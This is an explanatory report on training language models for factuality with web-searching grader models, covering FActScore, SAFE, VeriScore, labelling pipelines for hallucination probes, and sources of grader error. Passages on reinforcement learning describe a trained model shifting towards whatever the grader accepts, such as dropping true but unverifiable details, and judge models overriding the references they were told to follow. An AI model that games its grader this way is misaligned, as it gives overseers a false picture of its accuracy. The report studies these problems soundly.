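# Training for factuality on a grader model's labels: noise, dependence on the web, and reproducibility

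## Why a model with web search is used to judge facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent prose in which true and false statements look alike. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. To train a model not to produce them, developers need a way to check whether each thing it writes is right. This is easy for some kinds of work, since a developer can run a program against its tests or check a sum by computing it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that no consistent and precise method of this kind exists for long factual answers. Two reasoning models that they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, hallucinated at rates 10 and 13 percentage points above those of two related models without such reasoning. They suspect that this is because, without such a method, the training of reasoning models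 has concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected facts.

People can check a page of biography without an answer key, but the work is slow. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to compare chatbot biographies with Wikipedia. Texts averaging 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking cost about $4 a biography. A research group can afford that for a few hundred texts, but human checking is too slow for a training run that produces new answers at every step.

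A second language model could judge facts from memory more quickly, but its knowledge has gaps too. When Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT no documents, it estimated that 82% of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, were supported, compared with 42.5% according to human checkers. When it was given Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 48%. Models have learned a great deal since 2023, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still found in *EAVer* that models without special training in fact-checking lean strongly towards the verdict "supported", and that search did not reliably correct this.

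Many developers therefore use a strong model that can search the web and returns a verdict on each statement. This model is called a grader, and its verdict is called a grader label.

### Two grading tasks

"Grading" covers two quite different jobs. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a small town's public library opened, and the chatbot answers 1911. If somebody has already looked up the year and written it down as a reference answer, the grader only has to compare two short texts.

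Now suppose the visitor asks the chatbot to describe the library. It replies that the library opened in 1911, that a schoolteacher called Ada Finch founded it, and that it holds 40,000 books. The reply contains three claims, which are checkable statements taken from a longer answer. Nobody has prepared an answer to compare them with, so the grader has to look for evidence itself. Researchers call a grader that works without a prepared answer reference-free.

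*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the best-known test of the first kind. It has 4,326 short questions, each written to have a single answer that will not change over time. One person wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting page, and a second person answered it independently. The question was kept only if the two answers agreed. The grader compares the model's answer with this reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is marked incorrect because the extra name contradicts the reference.

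Reference answers can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty, mostly because questions were ambiguous or reputable sources contradicted each other. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed a reduced set of 1,218 questions and dropped 145 because of ambiguous answers and conflicting sources. For the remaining numeric questions, they replaced single figures with acceptable ranges, which alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. A faulty answer key is still a manageable problem, because anyone can inspect it and one correction fixes it for every later user.

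The drawback of short-answer tests is that they are narrow. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives good short answers also writes accurate long ones. There is some reason to doubt it, because Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were more likely to be wrong, and one-line answers are too short to show this pattern.

Laboratories use models both to compare answers with a reference answer and to check claims by searching the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results from SimpleQA, which uses the first method, and from a grader that searches. In the search-based evaluation, o3 first listed the claims in an answer that were relevant to the question. Separate runs of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, looked them up with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. The phrase "a model graded the answers" can describe either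 method, so readers need to know which one was used. Comparing an answer with the reference answer "Wout Weghorst" mostly requires reading comprehension, and success at it is poor evidence that the same model can find out who founded a library.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

The searching graders of today descend from a short line of scoring methods. FActScore, of 2023, set the pattern. Min and colleagues had noticed that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so that a single verdict on a sentence, let alone on a page, threw most of the detail away. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked every one against Wikipedia. The score of an answer is a plain fraction:

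FActScore = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the answer)

The average covers only the answers in which the model did not decline to reply. Min and colleagues checked whether a named source supports each fact, not whether the fact is true, and later work inherited this choice. They assumed that support is beyond dispute, that every fact has equal weight and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but many other subjects do not. The fraction also measures only precision, the share of what the model wrote that the source supports, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

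SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, still splits an answer into claims but checks them against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the original version as using GPT-3.5-turbo to read results retrieved through Serper, a commercial interface to the search engine. Searching the web lets SAFE check claims on almost any topic, including recent events, but two people who run the same check a month apart may see different pages. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps between splitting and searching: the model rewrites vague references, so that "she founded it" names the person and the library, and it discards claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE's score counts the number of supported claims as well as precision, to remove the advantage of short answers.

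Within months, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both earlier methods treat everything in a text as checkable. SAFE, for example, had extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" as claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. Human raters who compared claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore then sends each claim to Google as a search query, and a model reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

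The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). If an answer contains T claims and the search results support S of them, precision is P = S/T. Recall is R = S/K, capped at 1, where K is a target number of supported claims for that kind of question. Song and colleagues set K at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, against a target of 25, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and a score of 0.67.

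VeriScore's verdicts do not separate false claims from claims the search could not settle, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use them as training data. Song and colleagues began with three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. When people labelled 320 claims against the search results, they found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and only 9 contradicted. Because there were so few contradicted claims, Song and colleagues merged the last two classes into "unsupported". By those counts, the search had failed to settle about 94% of the unsupported claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from search snippets whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, now run with GPT-5.

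### Grader labels and the truth

Suppose that in the library example, the first two claims are true and the third is false. Ada Finch did found the library, but the only record is a minute book in the town archive. The grader finds nothing online and labels this true claim "not supported", which is a false alarm. The library holds 28,000 books, but an old travel page gives 40,000, so the grader labels the false claim of 40,000 "supported", which is a miss.

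Two rates describe these errors. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of true claims that the grader rejects, and the miss rate, m, is the share of false claims that it accepts. Interpreting either rate requires the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are false. Suppose a grader with an f of 10% and an m of 25% checks 100 claims with a base rate of 20% (the figures are invented). It rejects 8 of the 80 true claims and 15 of the 20 false ones, so more than a third of the 23 claims it labels as not supported are true. Zheng and colleagues, who call m the "false support rate", consider misses the more serious error in a fact-checker because they let false content pass as fact. In training, false alarms also do damage because they penalise a model for being right.

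The effect of the grader's errors on training also depends on how they are spread. If the grader misreads a page about the opening year on one run and reads it correctly on the next, the error is random and could have fallen on any claim. The mistake about Ada Finch is systematic, meaning that it recurs on a recognisable kind of claim. A grader that depends on the web will make it again for other founders of small institutions whose records never went online. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but training picks up patterns, so the model can learn the systematic errors.

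### One grader, three uses

Developers use grader labels to train a classifier that predicts them, to set a model's reward during training, and to score finished models.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated. They then used these labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it handles each word). Their simplest probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a probability that the detail is made up. It needs no search and can flag a detail while the model is still writing.

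The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen detail labeled "hallucinated" a higher score than a randomly chosen detail labeled "supported". Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ordering yields 1. The simple probe reached 0.87 on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. But Claude labeled the details, so the 0.87 measures how well the probe reproduces Claude's labels. How well it detects falsehood depends on how often those labels were right.

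The second use is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a numerical reward. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward. For example, if four descriptions of the library receive 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so the first ends up at +0.2, the middle two at zero and the last at −0.2. The program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the wording of the first answer slightly more likely and that of the last slightly less likely, with a limit on the size of each step. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever gets higher rewards. If the rewards come from grader labels, it shifts towards claims the grader accepts.

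The third use is scoring, for which FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore were designed. Often the grader that scores a model has already helped to train it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on claims labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and trained other probes to give rewards using attempted corrections that Gemini had also labelled. Their headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, was based on Gemini's verdicts too. They call Gemini their "ground truth supervision source" and acknowledge that most labels are "internally consistent by construction", though they report auditing many by hand. *FactAlign* (2024) does the same with SAFE. According to Amatya and colleagues, its training favours answers that score above the model's own average on SAFE, and its evaluation also follows SAFE's procedure, but with a Wikipedia search instead of Google.

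Teams reuse a searching grader mostly for practical reasons. It takes effort to build and check, and readers want figures they can compare with earlier work. But when the same grader labels the training data and evaluates the result, its errors affect both. Suppose it regularly rejects true claims about the founders of small institutions. The probe learns to flag such claims, the reward teaches the model to leave Ada Finch out, and the final evaluation records fewer unsupported claims even though the description of the library has got worse. Exposing this would take evidence that doesn't come from the grader, such as human checks or reference answers.

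Chen and colleagues trained their model against their own faster version of VeriScore and kept the original for the final evaluation. They present this as partial evidence that the model had not merely adapted to one judge. The evidence is only partial because both versions search Google through the same service, so a fact missing from the search results is unavailable to both.

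## Producing the labels, from a model's answer to a verdict on each claim

Two published pipelines show in detail how a long answer becomes training data. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label answers from five models, including Llama-3.3-70B. Prasad and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, had Gemini 2.5 Pro label answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google. Prasad and colleagues argue that checking facts with a model that searches the web is too slow and costly to do at every step of reinforcement learning, so they do it once and train probes on the results.

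The teams follow much the same procedure. They choose prompts, collect answers, pick out the details to check, search for evidence, give verdicts and attach the verdicts to the words of the answer. A short invented answer about the library from the earlier example can go through each step:

"Ada Finch founded the library in 1911. It moved to Mill Street in 1958 and holds 40,000 books."

Finch, 1911 and Mill Street are right. The library in fact moved in 1962, and it holds 28,000 books.

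### Prompts and answers

A team that pays to label each answer wants answers with many checkable details. Obeso and colleagues found that models often gave vague, generic answers to LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts published with SAFE, so they built LongFact++, which has about ten times as many prompts. For most of it, Claude Sonnet listed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and a frontier model then wrote 20 differently constructed questions on each. The rest consists of 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 prompts that ask for references throughout the answer, and 500 questions on landmark American court cases. Obeso and colleagues chose landmark cases because models often declined to answer questions about obscure ones, which left hardly anything to label.

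Both teams also add a sentence to every prompt asking for as many specific names, numbers, places and dates as possible. This gives the grader more to check and, as Prasad and colleagues point out, forces the model to make definite claims where it might otherwise hedge. But it also makes the answers atypical. Someone who simply asks about the library may get a vaguer reply with fewer mistakes, so the share of false claims in these data is a poor estimate of how often the model errs in ordinary use.

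Obeso and colleagues sample one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, while Prasad and colleagues sample four at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0.1 it nearly always picks its most likely wording. At 1.0, the model may write 1958 in one answer and 1962 in another, which gives a probe both a wrong and a right version of the same detail. But four answers to one question also overlap a good deal, so there are fewer distinct facts than labels. Prasad and colleagues' 21,064 training and validation prompts produced 84,256 answers, of which 76,849 remained after technical failures during checking.

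Obeso and colleagues add some short answers to quiz questions from TriviaQA, which a model can grade against reference answers. They sample five answers to each question and keep the question only if all five are right or all five are wrong. This produces clean labels but excludes questions the model gets right only some of the time.

### What to check

FActScore and SAFE would rewrite the library answer as freestanding claims, such as "Ada Finch founded the library" and "The library moved to Mill Street in 1958". Each claim states who did what, so a grader can judge it without seeing the rest. But a probe needs a label for particular words in the answer, and the rewritten claims no longer match its wording.

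Obeso and colleagues therefore label entity spans, the exact words that carry a checkable detail. In the library answer these are "Ada Finch", "1911", "Mill Street", "1958" and "40,000 books". Spans also suit a detector that runs while the model is writing, because the detector can judge a name as soon as it appears, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

Spans are a poor fit for errors in the relation between two real things. If Finch had only chaired the library's committee, her name and the library would both be real, and the false word would be "founded". Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limit of their approach. They gave Claude some freedom over what counts as an entity, and it sometimes marked a whole phrase. In answers by Llama-3.1-8B, the median span was five tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), and 90% of spans had 13 tokens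 or fewer. One of the longer spans was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", which could be false even though the Academy exists.

Prasad and colleagues also use the word "entity", but more loosely. Their instructions to Gemini cover names, dates, numbers and any checkable factual assertion. One example is "GPT-4 shows human-level performance on various professional benchmarks", which is a complete claim. Gemini has to copy it word for word, so it can still be matched to the text of the answer.

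Longer spans can capture false relations, but a single mistake gets the whole span marked as wrong. Prasad and colleagues describe a case where their trained model cited a 2018 paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known learning algorithm, with the wrong conference and author list. Their probes flagged the whole reference. When the model then had to repair it, it wrote that it did not recognise the algorithm, and so withdrew the part that was right.

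Graders also differ in how many details they extract. Prasad and colleagues have Gemini extract details in a separate stage, without search, and tell it to include anything doubtful. It found about 65 entities per answer. Obeso and colleagues have Claude extract, search and judge in a single prompt, and tell it to focus on details the model has plainly made up rather than small technicalities. A single prompt is simpler, but a grader that chooses its own targets may skip details that are hard to check, whereas a separate extraction stage fixes the list before any searching starts.

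Generous extraction requires more searches and fills the data with details that nobody would doubt. It also changes the percentages. If Gemini marked ten more trivially true details in every answer, the supported share would rise even though the answers were the same. The harm from sparse extraction is harder to see. In the training data of Obeso and colleagues, every token outside a marked span counts as not hallucinated, though it carries only a tenth of the weight of a token inside one. If the grader misses the wrong date "1958", the probe is weakly trained to treat it as correct.

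### Searching and judging

At the checking stage, Gemini receives the original question, the full answer and up to ten entities, each with a short note on what it refers to. Prasad and colleagues instruct it to search for every entity and not to rely on its own knowledge alone. Obeso and colleagues let Claude rely on what it confidently recalls as well as on what it finds. This is sensible for well-known facts, but some verdicts described as "labelled with web search" may not be based on a web page.

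Checking five million entities twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests. Prasad and colleagues quote a price of $35 per thousand search requests, so if each batch counts as one request, the searches cost roughly $35,000, compared with $350,000 for checking the entities one at a time. But the grader may search less thoroughly for a detail that is hard to find, such as the founder of a small library, when it has nine others to check in the same request.

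Both teams require a detail to be correct in its context, not merely to exist. Otherwise the grader would have to accept "1958" wherever it appeared, because it was a real year, and almost any real name in almost any sentence. A sentence can also be partly wrong. Prasad and colleagues give Gemini the example "Clifford is a small, red dog", about a dog from children's books who is red but enormous. The span "red" is supported even though "small" is wrong, but the full sentence, taken as one span, is not supported. Two graders who agree on every fact about Clifford can therefore produce different labels if they divide the sentence differently.

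Judging in context can also make a label cover more than factual errors. In another printed example, the probes flagged the name *Carlson v. Green* in an answer by the trained model, and Gemini agreed that it was an error. *Carlson v. Green* is a real Supreme Court case, but the user had asked about a different one, and the label "not supported" doesn't distinguish an irrelevant case from an invented one.

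Each pipeline allows three verdicts: supported, not supported and insufficient information. "Not supported" covers both details that sources contradict and details that look fabricated. When a search finds nothing, the choice between "not supported" and "insufficient information" therefore depends on a judgement about how well the web covers the subject. A journal article from 2018 should leave some trace online, so when Gemma cited one that left none, Gemini reasonably labelled it fabricated. But the founder of a small library may not be mentioned online at all.

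Suppose the grader checks the library answer and finds pages that confirm 1911 and Mill Street, and a local newspaper that dates the move to 1962. It labels the first two details supported and "1958" not supported. This grader is more cautious than the one in the earlier example, so it returns "insufficient information" when it finds nothing about Ada Finch. It labels the figure of 40,000 books supported because an old travel page gives that number.

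### Checking twice with the same grader

Obeso and colleagues run the verification once. Prasad and colleagues have Gemini verify every entity a second time, independently. They call this majority voting, but they keep a verdict only if both runs agree. Otherwise, they change the label to "insufficient information". Suppose the first run on the library answer accepted the figure of 40,000 books, but the second rejects it after finding the town council's page, which gives 28,000. The label for that figure becomes "insufficient information", and the other four verdicts stay the same.

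How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Take 1,000 claims, with invented error rates. On 100 of them the grader is wrong every time, because the web pages it relies on are wrong or missing. On each of the other 900 it has a 10% chance of a careless slip that reverses the verdict. A single run produces 100 + 90 = 190 wrong labels. With two independent runs, the outcomes for the 900 claims are:

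- both runs right: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, or 729 claims;
- both runs wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 9 claims;
- the runs disagree: the remaining 18%, or 162 claims, which go to "insufficient information".

On the 100 systematically difficult claims, both runs give the same wrong verdict. The team keeps 838 labels, of which 109 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 19% to 13%. But 100 of the 109 remaining errors are systematic, compared with 100 of 190 before. Further runs would remove most of the other nine errors but none of the systematic ones. Agreement between runs is evidence that the grader is consistent, but it doesn't rule out errors that the grader makes every time.

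Real runs are also less independent than these. Prasad and colleagues use the same model, instructions and search tool both times, at a temperature of 0.1, so even some careless mistakes are likely to recur. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that collects several critiques of each answer from one critic model to reduce the variance of any single critique. An error common to all the critiques also survives this method. Removing such an error would take a grader with different weaknesses, or evidence that the first grader could not reach.

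A second run also doubles the cost. For the same money, a team could label twice as many answers once. If most errors are random, a classifier trained on the larger set can average many of them out, so a second run is more useful when individual labels matter, as they do in a test set.

After two runs, Prasad and colleagues had the following labels:

| Verdict | Entities | Share | Average per answer |
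|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3,256,282 | 65.5% | 42 |
| Not supported | 1,139,809 | 22.9% | 15 |
| Insufficient information | 577,678 | 11.6% | 8 |
| Total | 4,973,769 | 100% | 65 |

The figure for "insufficient information" combines two groups of entities. For some, such as Ada Finch, both runs found too little evidence. For others, at least one run found enough evidence to reach a firm verdict, but the runs disagreed.

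### Finding the words again

The grader returns a list of verdicts, each with the text of the span it labels. A program then has to find that text in the answer, which can fail because graders do not always copy accurately and can even invent text. Obeso and colleagues describe a grader that corrected a statement about Accel Partners investing $5 million in Facebook, when the answer had never mentioned Accel Partners. To guard against such errors, they discard any span that does not match the answer exactly.

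Exact matching keeps such inventions out of the data, but it also discards good verdicts on slightly misquoted text. If Claude returned "40000 books" without the comma, the program would find no match, and the figure would lose its label and count as background. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* instead uses an algorithm to restore paraphrased or slightly expanded annotations to the original wording. This saves more labels but may attach a verdict to the wrong words.

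If "1911" appeared twice in the answer, once for the library and once for the town hall, a verdict on "1911" could apply to either. Prasad and colleagues have Gemini extend a repeated span until it is unique, for example to "the library in 1911".

Finally, the program gives each token the label of its span. Some tokens lie only partly inside a span, so the program needs a rule for them. *LEMON* (2026), which trains a detector on answers based on supplied documents, marks a token as incorrect if even one of its characters falls inside a hallucinated span. This is meant to capture the edges of a false phrase, but it also mislabels a few harmless characters. Correct tokens within a span can also be mislabeled. A model may split "1958" into "19" and "58", and both tokens receive the label "hallucinated" even if only the "58" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues adjust the training of their probes to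 allow for this.

### Turning three verdicts into two labels

A probe that predicts whether a detail is hallucinated learns from yes-or-no labels, so somebody has to decide what to do with "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues count it as hallucinated. Prasad and colleagues count only "not supported". Applied to the library answer, the two treatments give these results:

| Span | In fact | First run | Second run | Obeso and colleagues, first run only | Prasad and colleagues, both runs |
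|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Finch | true | insufficient | insufficient | hallucinated | unsettled |
| 1911 | true | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Mill Street | true | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| 1958 | false | not supported | not supported | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| 40,000 books | false | supported | not supported | supported | unsettled |

The treatments agree on three of the five spans. Obeso and colleagues' rule labels Ada Finch, a true detail, as a hallucination. A single run labels the false number of books as supported, but would have flagged it if the council's page had come up first. Prasad and colleagues' procedure gives no firm verdict on either span.

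Prasad and colleagues are less clear about what then happens to the unsettled spans. Their main description of the pipeline refers to separating hallucinations from supported claims, which suggests that they leave these spans out of training. But their appendix describes the probe's task as predicting whether an entity is "Not Supported (hallucinatory) or not", which would make the spans negatives, along with the supported ones. Treating the span about the 40,000 books as a negative would teach the probe that a false figure is acceptable, whereas leaving it out would teach the probe nothing.

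A good argument for counting unverifiable details as hallucinated is that invented details are often impossible to contradict. No web page states that a made-up witness did not attend a trial, so a rule that required contradiction would miss many inventions. Obeso and colleagues also instruct Claude to choose "insufficient information" for highly specific or obscure claims that it cannot confirm, which are the kind one would expect a model to invent. The objection is that true details about obscure subjects get the same label. Counting unverifiable details as hallucinated therefore lowers the miss rate m but raises the false alarm rate f, and the extra false alarms mainly affect claims about people and institutions that the web covers badly.

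Treating contradicted and unmentioned claims alike is easier to defend when the evidence is a fixed document. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), people compared sentences with supplied sources, and both "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" counted as unfaithful. The test was whether the answer kept to its sources, and a statement that the sources do not mention usually fails it. On the open web, a search may find nothing because the web lacks the evidence, even if the statement is true.

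We can estimate the size of the effect from Prasad and colleagues' counts. If only "not supported" counts as hallucinated and the unsettled entities are negatives, 22.9% of the labels are positive. Leaving out the unsettled entities raises this to 25.9%. Under Obeso and colleagues' rule, the same answers and verdicts would give 34.5%, about one and a half times the first figure. The 34.5% is probably somewhat too high for a pipeline with a single run, because some of the entities on which the two runs disagreed would have been judged supported in the first run.

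The unsettled entities make up about a third of those Gemini did not mark as supported, compared with about 94% for unsettled claims in the human check of VeriScore described earlier. Part of the difference must come from better searching, since Gemini could look for evidence while VeriScore's checkers had only search snippets. But the definitions also changed. VeriScore's third verdict covered everything short of a contradiction, whereas Gemini may label a detail "not supported" because it looks fabricated. Some of the apparent progress in settling claims therefore comes from changing what the grader may conclude when it finds no evidence.

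## Where the grader's errors come from

In the library example, the grader gave Ada Finch the wrong label because its search found nothing. A grader can also make a mistake before it searches or after it finds the right page. Another invented sentence about the library, this time a true one, illustrates both cases: "Until it moved in 1962, the library had the largest newspaper collection in the county."

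### Extraction

Before it can search, the grader has to rewrite the model's sentence as a claim that stands on its own. Suppose it leaves out the date and writes "The library has the largest newspaper collection in the county", but the county record office's collection has since become larger. The grader finds the record office's website and labels the claim not supported. That label is correct for the rewritten claim, but the model's original sentence was true.

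In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 451 facts that SAFE's extractor had taken from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete facts had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous name or term, and 6% were missing one side of a comparison. For example, one answer stated that gold could lose 20–50% of its value or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted only that the price could drop by 20–50% or more.

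The extractor also left out about 1.2 relations between facts per answer, compared with 24.5 facts extracted. If an answer describes two real events but wrongly presents one as the cause of the other, the grader can approve both events and never check the causal link. The labels don't show this error because the false part was never extracted as a claim. A lost condition is easier to find, because comparing the extracted claim with the original sentence shows what is missing.

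Better extraction can fix some of these errors. Liu and colleagues had three models look for incomplete and missing facts, then had a model rewrite or add them. This cut incomplete facts by 19% compared with the best rival method and missing facts by 37%. Each model agreed only weakly with the annotators about which facts were faulty, so the method worked by pooling everything any of the three flagged. Obeso and colleagues avoid rewriting by copying exact spans from the answer, but the grader still has to consider the words around each span.

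### Search

Suppose the claim keeps its date, but the only evidence for it is a survey of county newspapers printed in 1955. The grader finds the library's website, which does not mention the collection, and some pages about other libraries, so it cannot tell whether the claim is true but obscure or made up.

Human annotators run into the same difficulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FACTORY*, a set of 10,156 prompts for long factual answers, and had 39 annotators check the prompts. Six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered prompts from this set and two older ones using retrieved passages. For each model and prompt set, annotators searched online for evidence on 100 sentences, spending about 12 minutes on each. They found support for roughly 90% of the claims in answers to prompts from LongFact, one of the older sets, but for only about 60% in answers to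 the 421 hardest FACTORY prompts.

The remaining 40% includes claims that annotators marked "inconclusive", which lowered the score as much as false ones, though Chen, Li and colleagues summarise it all as "not factual". The researchers kept prompts on which Llama models scored below 60% in an automatic check based on VeriScore, then used a similar test of Claude and GPT models to pick the hard ones. Models can score low on a prompt because they make things up about the subject or because there is little evidence about it to find. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on the share of false claims, and an unknown part of it is true claims like the one about the newspaper collection.

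*Factcheck-Bench* (2023) gives a rough idea of how many claims no search can settle. Of 661 checkable claims from ChatGPT's answers, 21 (about 3%) remained undetermined after annotators looked for evidence by hand. The questions were fairly ordinary, so the share would presumably be higher for claims about small libraries.

How a grader handles missing evidence depends heavily on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared seven judge models with human labels on 900 answers to quiz questions. The judges' input included a short reference answer for each question. One prompt's instruction was to check whether the reference supported everything in the answer, while another's was to object only to contradictions and false specifics. A correct answer that added a true detail missing from the reference would fail under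 the first prompt and pass under the second.

With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 answers that the human annotator had judged correct and accepted 4 of the 401 incorrect ones. With the other prompt, it rejected 76 correct answers and accepted 47 incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less: it rejected 84 correct answers with the stricter prompt and 54 with the other, and accepted 43 and 58 incorrect ones. Both are strong models, but they made very different errors with the same strict prompt. These judges compared answers with a reference instead of searching, but a grader that has found only one thin page about a library is in much the same position.

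### Sources

A search can also return pages that are wrong. If the county museum wrongly claims on its website that its own newspaper collection was the largest in the 1950s, a grader that relies on that page will reject the true claim about the library. If the model has made the same error as the source, the grader will miss it, as with the old travel page that gave 40,000 books.

A grader that relies on the first page it opens runs a considerable risk of error, because ordinary search results vary in quality. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) examined ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with answers checked by people. A language model compared the pages with the reference answers and judged 51.7% of them correct. This figure doesn't separate pages with a false answer from pages that never answer the question, and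 the model will have made some mistakes in judging them.

A growing share of these pages contains text from language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from web crawls between 2019 and August 2026, correcting for errors in the software that detects AI text. They estimate that a language model wrote or edited text on about 24% of pages now, and that this share has been rising by 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Such text isn't necessarily false, but it can include claims that a model made up, on pages that other models later search.

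AI search engines cite machine-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could retrieve, a detector classed about 16% as machine-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the pages were accurate, so their figures indicate how often a grader might retrieve such a page but don't measure how often this would cause a grading error.

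Suppose a chatbot invents the claim that Ada Finch was a suffragette, and a content site publishes it. Months later, another model makes the same claim, and the grader finds the site and labels the claim supported. A second run finds the same page and gives the same label. In the data, this error looks better founded than a correct verdict from a difficult search, because it has a source and two matching labels. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the engines cited 28 apparently machine-written pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". Relying on such a page would be even more circular, because the grader would partly be repeating another model's fact-check.

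Some web pages are written to mislead. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish machine-written lists of the best products to rank their own first. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* simulates this kind of manipulation using a pool of pages in which plausible but wrong details replace the true ones. A grader may detect a planted page if other sources contradict it, but it then has to choose which to rely on.

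Three verdicts give the grader few options for that decision. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), an automatic fact-checking system, adds a fourth for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Without it, no verdict would show that the grader had found evidence on both sides, such as the museum's boast and the printed survey.

### Reading

The grader can get the verdict wrong even when it has found the right page. For example, it might open a survey of newspapers that has a table of collections by year, and read the row for 1975 instead of 1955.

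While training their fact-checker, EAVer, Zheng and colleagues collected 794 reading errors to correct, cases where the model gave the wrong verdict even though the evidence already retrieved was enough for the right one. The model had accepted unsupported claims in 405 of them and rejected supported ones in 389. The even split may reflect their selection more than the natural pattern, since they wanted corrections in both directions, but the examples show that reading errors occur both ways. These errors are among the easiest to detect because a second reader can compare the verdict with the retrieved evidence.

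The grader may also read the page correctly but then judge by what it learned in training instead of the page. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with questions from four datasets, replacing each correct reference answer with a false one of the same type. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, "Joyce John II" might replace Gianluigi Buffon. They told the judge model to go by the reference and had it grade two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed the instructions would accept Joyce John II and reject Buffon.

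Many judges didn't grade by the replaced references. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the replacements. Rejecting every answer would score 50%, and Lee and colleagues found that the judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the replaced reference. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers used the judge's own mistaken answer as the replacement, so it wasn't caused by an inability to follow the format. Firmer instructions only reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

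In fact-checking, the same tendency would produce a false alarm when a page confirms a claim that contradicts the grader's memory, such as a change of library director last month. It would produce a miss when the model names the old director, the grader's memory agrees, and the grader disregards the page about the new one. But ignoring the page gives the right label when the page is wrong and the grader's memory is correct. Lee and colleagues treat every departure from the reference as an error because they told their judges to follow it. They do not claim that their results carry over to fact verification, but their work shows that a cited page need not be the basis of the verdict.

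### The claim itself

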